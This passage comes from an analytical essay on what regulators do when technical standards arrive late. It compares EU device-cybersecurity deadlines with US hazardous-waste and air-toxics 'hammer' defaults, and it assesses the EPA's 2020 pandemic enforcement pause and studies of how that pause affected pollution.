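An assessor gives a company a specific answer about its product where the law is vague. The certificate does not carry the presumption of conformity, but it is good evidence of care if an authority later disagrees. However, assessors have to interpret the same open wording, and they may do so differently. From August 2024 they could at least use the published text of EN 18031 as a common reference, even though the Commission had not yet cited it. The company that makes hiring software has no such option under the AI Act.

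The postponement meant that the notified bodies never faced the full demand, so it is uncertain whether they could have met it. In an invented example, if manufacturers had 6,000 designs to assess and 40 bodies could each handle five a month, the work would take 30 months. Most companies would have to stop selling or break the law while they waited. Under a system like this one, a late standard therefore leaves manufacturers without instructions and sends them all to the assessors at the same time.

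The citation in January 2025 removed most of that demand. The rest came mainly from payment equipment and devices that fell under the other restrictions. Manufacturers then had six months to apply the standards before the duties took effect, as planned, on 1 August 2025.

### What the two delays cost

The EU's delay let companies sell connected devices for another year without meeting the new duties, and people may use a router or a baby monitor for years. The harm is hard to estimate in euros because it depends on how many devices criminals break into and how many manufacturers had already improved their products. The directive limits the lasting effect because its duties, unlike the AI Act's, apply to each unit a manufacturer puts on the market after the start date, even if the model is old.

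The Commission could have made a smaller exception by letting the duties begin in August 2024 and asking authorities to spare manufacturers that had applied to a notified body or were working to the published standard, much as the FAA spared pilots who had ordered a module. Authorities could then have acted against a company that gave every camera the same password. But national authorities enforce the directive, so the Commission would have had to rely on all of them to be lenient in the same way. Changing the start date in the law gave companies more certainty than the FAA's policy gave pilots.

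Outsiders cannot easily judge compliance since August 2025, because most manufacturers declare their own products compliant and authorities test only a sample. Drone registrations give a rough idea of how many pilots have the equipment, and they suggest that a short, fixed delay can leave many people unequipped if nobody checks afterwards.

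## US pollution law: defaults for late standards, and one measured pause in enforcement

The FAA and the European Commission gave companies more time when a standard was late. The US Congress has sometimes done the opposite with a hammer provision, a default that takes effect if the regulator misses its deadline for writing a standard. The default is usually harsher or more awkward than the standard would have been, so companies lose money when the regulator is slow.

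### Landfill bans with dates in the law

A 1976 law gave the EPA eighteen months to write its main rules on hazardous waste, but the agency issued them in May 1980, about two years late. Congress therefore had good reason to doubt that the EPA would meet its deadlines. When Congress amended the law in 1984, it made many of the new provisions take effect whether or not the agency had acted, as the law review article *The 1984 RCRA Amendments* explains.

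The amendments set dates after which firms could no longer dispose of hazardous waste on land, including in landfills, unless they first treated it to a standard set by the EPA. A factory with drums of used solvent, for example, might have to burn the solvent before it could bury the ash. If the EPA had not written a standard, firms had almost no lawful way to bury the waste.

The U.S. Code counts the deadlines from 8 November 1984:

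| Wastes | Deadline | Default if the EPA had not acted |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | Ban |
| Liquids with cyanides, metals or PCBs, and some others | 8 July 1987 | Ban |
| First third of the other listed wastes | 8 August 1988 | Restrictions on landfills and waste ponds |
| Second third | 8 June 1989 | The same restrictions |
| All the rest | 8 May 1990 | Ban, including on wastes left over from the first two thirds |

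The restrictions were mild. A firm could keep using a landfill or pond if the site met the technical requirements for new sites and the firm certified that it had looked for treatment capacity and found no practical alternative.

The EPA's rules for the first two thirds took effect on the statutory dates, according to EPA (1988) and EPA (1989). But both rounds left some wastes without a standard and under the milder default. The agency took more care to avoid the outright ban. EPA (1990) announced the last set of standards on 8 May 1990, the day the ban would have begun. They covered 349 listed wastes, including those left over from the first two rounds. Firms then had three months to comply, and the EPA could give them up to two more years if the country lacked the plants to treat a particular waste.

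Congress gave the EPA six months to decide on each waste it listed after 1984 but set no default if the agency missed the deadline. The EPA missed those deadlines, and the Environmental Defense Fund sued. The agency needed four more rules, issued between 1991 and 1998, to clear the backlog and fix an earlier rule, according to EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*. This suggests the threat of a ban made a difference, though the EPA might have missed a six-month deadline even if Congress had threatened one.

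### A separate limit for each plant

Congress chose a slower default for air pollution. Until 1990 the Clean Air Act required the EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants, such as arsenic compounds, enough to leave an "ample margin of safety" for public health. The D.C. Circuit (2007) recounted that the EPA issued only seven standards in twenty years and that Congress decided the approach had "worked poorly".

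In 1990 Congress replaced this test with a list of about 190 pollutants and a benchmark that the EPA could calculate. For existing plants, a standard must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the cleanest 12% of plants in the industry. In an industry with 50 plants, the EPA averages the emissions of the six cleanest. The agency listed 174 types of industrial facility, and Congress wanted standards for all of them by 15 November 2000.

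Section 112(j) of the Act supplies the default for large plants whose standard is late. In the U.S. Code it works like this:

1. Eighteen months after the EPA misses its deadline, each plant has to apply for a permit.
2. The state, or the EPA, works out the limit that would have applied if the standard had come on time, and writes it into the permit.
3. A new plant has to meet the limit immediately. An existing plant has up to three years.
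4. If the EPA issues the standard before the state approves the application, the permit uses the standard. If it comes later, the state revises the permit at the next renewal and may give the plant up to eight years to adjust.

A plant that applies for its permit on time doesn't break this requirement by not having one while it waits. This gives plants fairly good notice, because each one gets its own limit in writing before anyone can fine it for exceeding that limit. But the process can take years. If a standard was due in November 2000 and the state took eighteen months to process the application, an existing plant might not have to comply until November 2006.

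### The EPA postponed the default

The first large test came in 1999, eighteen months after an interim deadline for about a quarter of the standards. The EPA moved the application date from May to December to avoid "unnecessary paperwork" (EPA, *Hazardous Air Pollutants*, 1999).

The second test was larger. By 15 May 2002 the EPA had not issued standards for 56 types of facility, which included about 84,000 plants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Toxics*. A month earlier the agency had split the application into two parts. Plants had to send basic information by the original date, which the EPA expected to cost them $9 million, or a little over $100 each. They had two more years to send the expensive part, proposing a limit.

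The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued. It first agreed with the EPA to cut the two years to one, but almost all of the 110 public comments opposed some part of the deal. Companies and state regulators objected to the shorter deadline. The EPA agreed in its *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants for Source Categories* (2003) that the shorter deadline would have led to "wasteful expenditures" on applications that nobody was likely to act on. The final settlement gave each type of plant an application date shortly after the date by which the EPA had promised to finish its standard. If the agency met those dates, no plant would have to file the second part.

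This seems to have worked. According to West Virginia DEP (2003), the state's environmental regulator, the EPA signed 13 overdue standards on 28 February 2003, about two weeks before it would have been too late to spare those plants from filing applications. The agency issued the last of the original standards in February 2004.

Since then, section 112(j) has mattered only when a court strikes down a whole standard. Environmental groups won cases that removed the standards for makers of PVC plastic in 2005 and for brick, clay ceramics and industrial boilers in 2007. In the EPA's view, the default then applied again. *Requirements for Control Technology Determinations for Major Sources* (EPA, 2010) gives an example of a permit with such a limit, for a gas-fired boiler owned by the waste company Veolia. But the EPA conceded in a fact sheet (EPA, 2010) that its rule did not explain how states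 should handle plants after a court ruling. The agency issued a new boiler standard in March 2011 and then suspended it for reconsideration (McCarthy, 2012, *EPA's Boiler MACT*). For several years, then, boiler operators had no working national standard and no clear instructions for the default. Morales, writing about mercury from power plants in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review*, called the air-pollution hammers "relatively untested".

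### From seven standards to ninety-six

The EPA issued 96 rules covering the 174 types of facility between 1990 and 2004, about seven a year, compared with roughly one every three years before 1990. Most were late, and the last came 39 months after the final deadline. GAO, the congressional auditor, also counted every requirement that the 1990 amendments had placed on the air toxics programme, as reported in Government Executive's *EPA implementation of air toxics program inadequate* (2006). Of the 303 that had fallen due, the EPA had met 12 (4%) on time and 202 late, and had not met the other 89.

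The hammer was only part of the reason for the faster pace. Congress had also named the pollutants, set firm dates and told the EPA to base standards on what the cleanest plants already achieved instead of on safe levels of exposure. That last change probably contributed most, because it was easier for the EPA to rely on measurements than to argue over health risks.

Still, deadlines without a default have worked badly. The Act requires the EPA to review each standard later, but no default applies if a review is late. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2022) looked at 28 overdue reviews that were under way in November 2021 and found that the EPA had begun 25 of them because of court orders, legal settlements or the Inspector General's own recommendations. Without a default, the EPA seems to act mainly when someone sues or audits it.

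### What six months of delay is worth

An invented example shows how the law's design changes what companies want. A factory would have to spend $20,000 a month running a filter once a standard applies, and the standard arrives six months late. If the law has a default limit, applying for a permit costs the factory $30,000. The table shows how much the delay saves or costs the factory, compared with a standard that arrives on time.

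| Design | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties wait for the standard, and the factory leaves the filter off | 6 × $20,000 | Gains $120,000 |
| An equally strict default applies from the missed deadline | 6 × $0 − $30,000 | Loses $30,000 |
| A stricter default applies, and the filter costs $25,000 a month | 6 × −$5,000 − $30,000 | Loses $60,000 |
| The duty and fines start on a fixed date regardless | 6 × $0 | Gains nothing |

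If 500 factories are in the same position, a six-month delay is worth a total of $60 million to their owners when penalties wait. The owners could afford to send the regulator many lawyers and detailed objections. Under the stricter default, the delay would cost them $30 million, so they would want to help the regulator finish the standard.

The fixed date, which the EU adopted for its high-risk AI rules, removes the gain but adds the risk of guessing wrong. If the factory buys the filter early and then has to replace it, the delay costs it $40,000.

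The details of a default matter just as much. Section 112(j) takes effect eighteen months after the missed deadline, so the factory would keep the whole $120,000 from a six-month delay. It would save $360,000 before it had to apply for a permit. The default therefore gives companies a reason to hurry the regulator only when the delay is long.

A strict default can also reverse who gains from delay. An environmental group that prefers the default to any standard the agency is likely to write could use the same tactics to slow the work down.

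### Objections to hammers

The most obvious complaint about a hammer is that it makes companies bear the consequences of the regulator's failure. Industry as a whole may have some influence over how fast an agency works, but a single small plant has almost none. In 2002 businesses estimated that the second part of the application would cost $10,000 to $50,000 per plant. For 84,000 plants, that comes to $840 million to $4.2 billion. The EPA was spending $17 million a year on writing the standards and had asked Congress to cut this to $12 million for 2003. Hiring more people to write standards would have been far cheaper than having every plant work out its own limit.

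State regulators had not caused the delay either, but they would have had to check those applications. That helps explain why they joined companies in opposing the Sierra Club's first settlement.

Serious consequences for missing a deadline may also lead to poor standards. The EPA said its May 1990 waste standards were based on available information and open to revision. A court later found part of them too weak, because waste that is hazardous for one property, such as being corrosive, may contain other dangerous chemicals that also need treatment. Courts struck down several air standards too, but the EPA issued one of them, the boiler rule, years after its deadline, so it is hard to blame haste for that failure.

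The EPA twice weakened the default for late air-pollution standards by changing its own rules. A default works as a threat only if the agency can't easily postpone it, so Congress has to write the date into the statute and someone outside the agency has to be willing to sue.

A default would also be harder to design for hiring software. The best-performing 12% rule could in principle be copied, so that until a standard came out, no product could have a wider age gap than the average of the best 12% on the market. But somebody would first have to measure the gap in every product in the same way, and nobody does that yet. The milder waste default would be easier to adapt. Until the standard came out, the company could sell its software only after certifying that it had looked for ways to narrow the gap and had adopted every practical one. The regulator could check that certification without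 anyone having to set a numerical limit.

### A pause in pollution enforcement in 2020

The EPA's pause in enforcing existing rules also led to one of the few measurements of what happens when a regulator stops enforcing. On 26 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the agency's head of enforcement, Susan Bodine, announced a temporary policy of leniency. The plants already had limits and knew what they were, so the episode can't show how companies behave when a standard is missing.

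The policy was narrower than much of the coverage suggested. The EPA did not expect to seek penalties for missed monitoring, testing, training and reporting if the pandemic was the cause (Bodine 2020, *COVID-19 Implications for EPA's Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Program*). A plant had to record what it had missed, when and why. If its pollution controls failed, it had to tell the regulator quickly, and the EPA would consider the circumstances before deciding what to do. The policy did not cover crimes or accidental spills.

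Bodine also specified that the EPA would apply the leniency to anything that happened during the pause, even after the pause had ended, a point the EU and South Korea left open. The policy expired on 31 August 2020, according to Brookings' *Amid COVID-19, don’t ignore the links*.

The economists Persico and Johnson (2020), in *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic*, compared counties with at least six industrial sites on the EPA's register of toxic releases with counties that had fewer. They used daily readings of fine particles, which can get deep into the lungs, for about a month on each side of the announcement. Pollution in the more industrial counties rose by 0.82 micrograms per cubic metre relative to the others, or about 12%. (The working paper gives 9% in one place. The published version, *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, gives 11.8%.)

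The rise is relative, as in the study of California's heat standard. Traffic was falling everywhere, so the air may have become cleaner in both groups of counties, but by less in the industrial ones.

The timing makes the result less certain. Lockdowns began in the same weeks, and factories and offices responded to them differently. The researchers controlled for stay-at-home orders and for how far people travelled, using mobile phone data. But the pollution equation in the working paper has no control for weather, which strongly affects fine particle levels. It also has no separate term for changes that affected every county after 26 March, so a general rise that spring could look like an effect of the policy. And the study doesn't follow individual plants, so it can't show whether those that skipped their tests were the ones that polluted more.

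The researchers also estimated the effect on COVID-19, and these figures deserve much less weight. Their data on cases and deaths began on 22 March, four days before the announcement, which is too short a period to show that the two groups of counties had been on similar paths. The estimates also moved a lot between versions:

| Source | More cases | More deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Updated working paper, mid-2020 | 39% | 19% |
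| Published version | 53% | 10.6% |
| Rough estimate from a study of wind direction | under 2% | about 3% |

The last row comes from Austin, Carattini and colleagues (2020), who used daily changes in the wind to separate the effect of pollution from other differences between counties. They found that one microgram less of fine particles meant about 2% fewer cases and 3% to 4% fewer deaths, according to Medical Xpress' *Current air pollution tied to more severe COVID-19 outcomes, study finds* (2020). The table scales these effects to a rise of 0.82 micrograms. Such a small change in the air seems unlikely to have raised cases by half.

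Andrew Wheeler, who ran the EPA at the time, rejected the study, according to Canary Media's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases*. A separate Californian study, *Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability*, found signs that oil companies may have polluted as much after the state's shutdown as before it, but not enough evidence to say the same about manufacturers.

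Better evidence may never become available, because the EPA generally did not ask plants to make up missed tests that they would normally run more often than every three months. Some plants therefore have no record of what they emitted that spring.
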